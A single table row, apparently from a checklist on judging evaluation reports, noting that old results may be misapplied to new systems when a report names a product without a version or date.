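| When does the verdict expire? | Applying an old result to a new system | The report names a product but gives no version or date |
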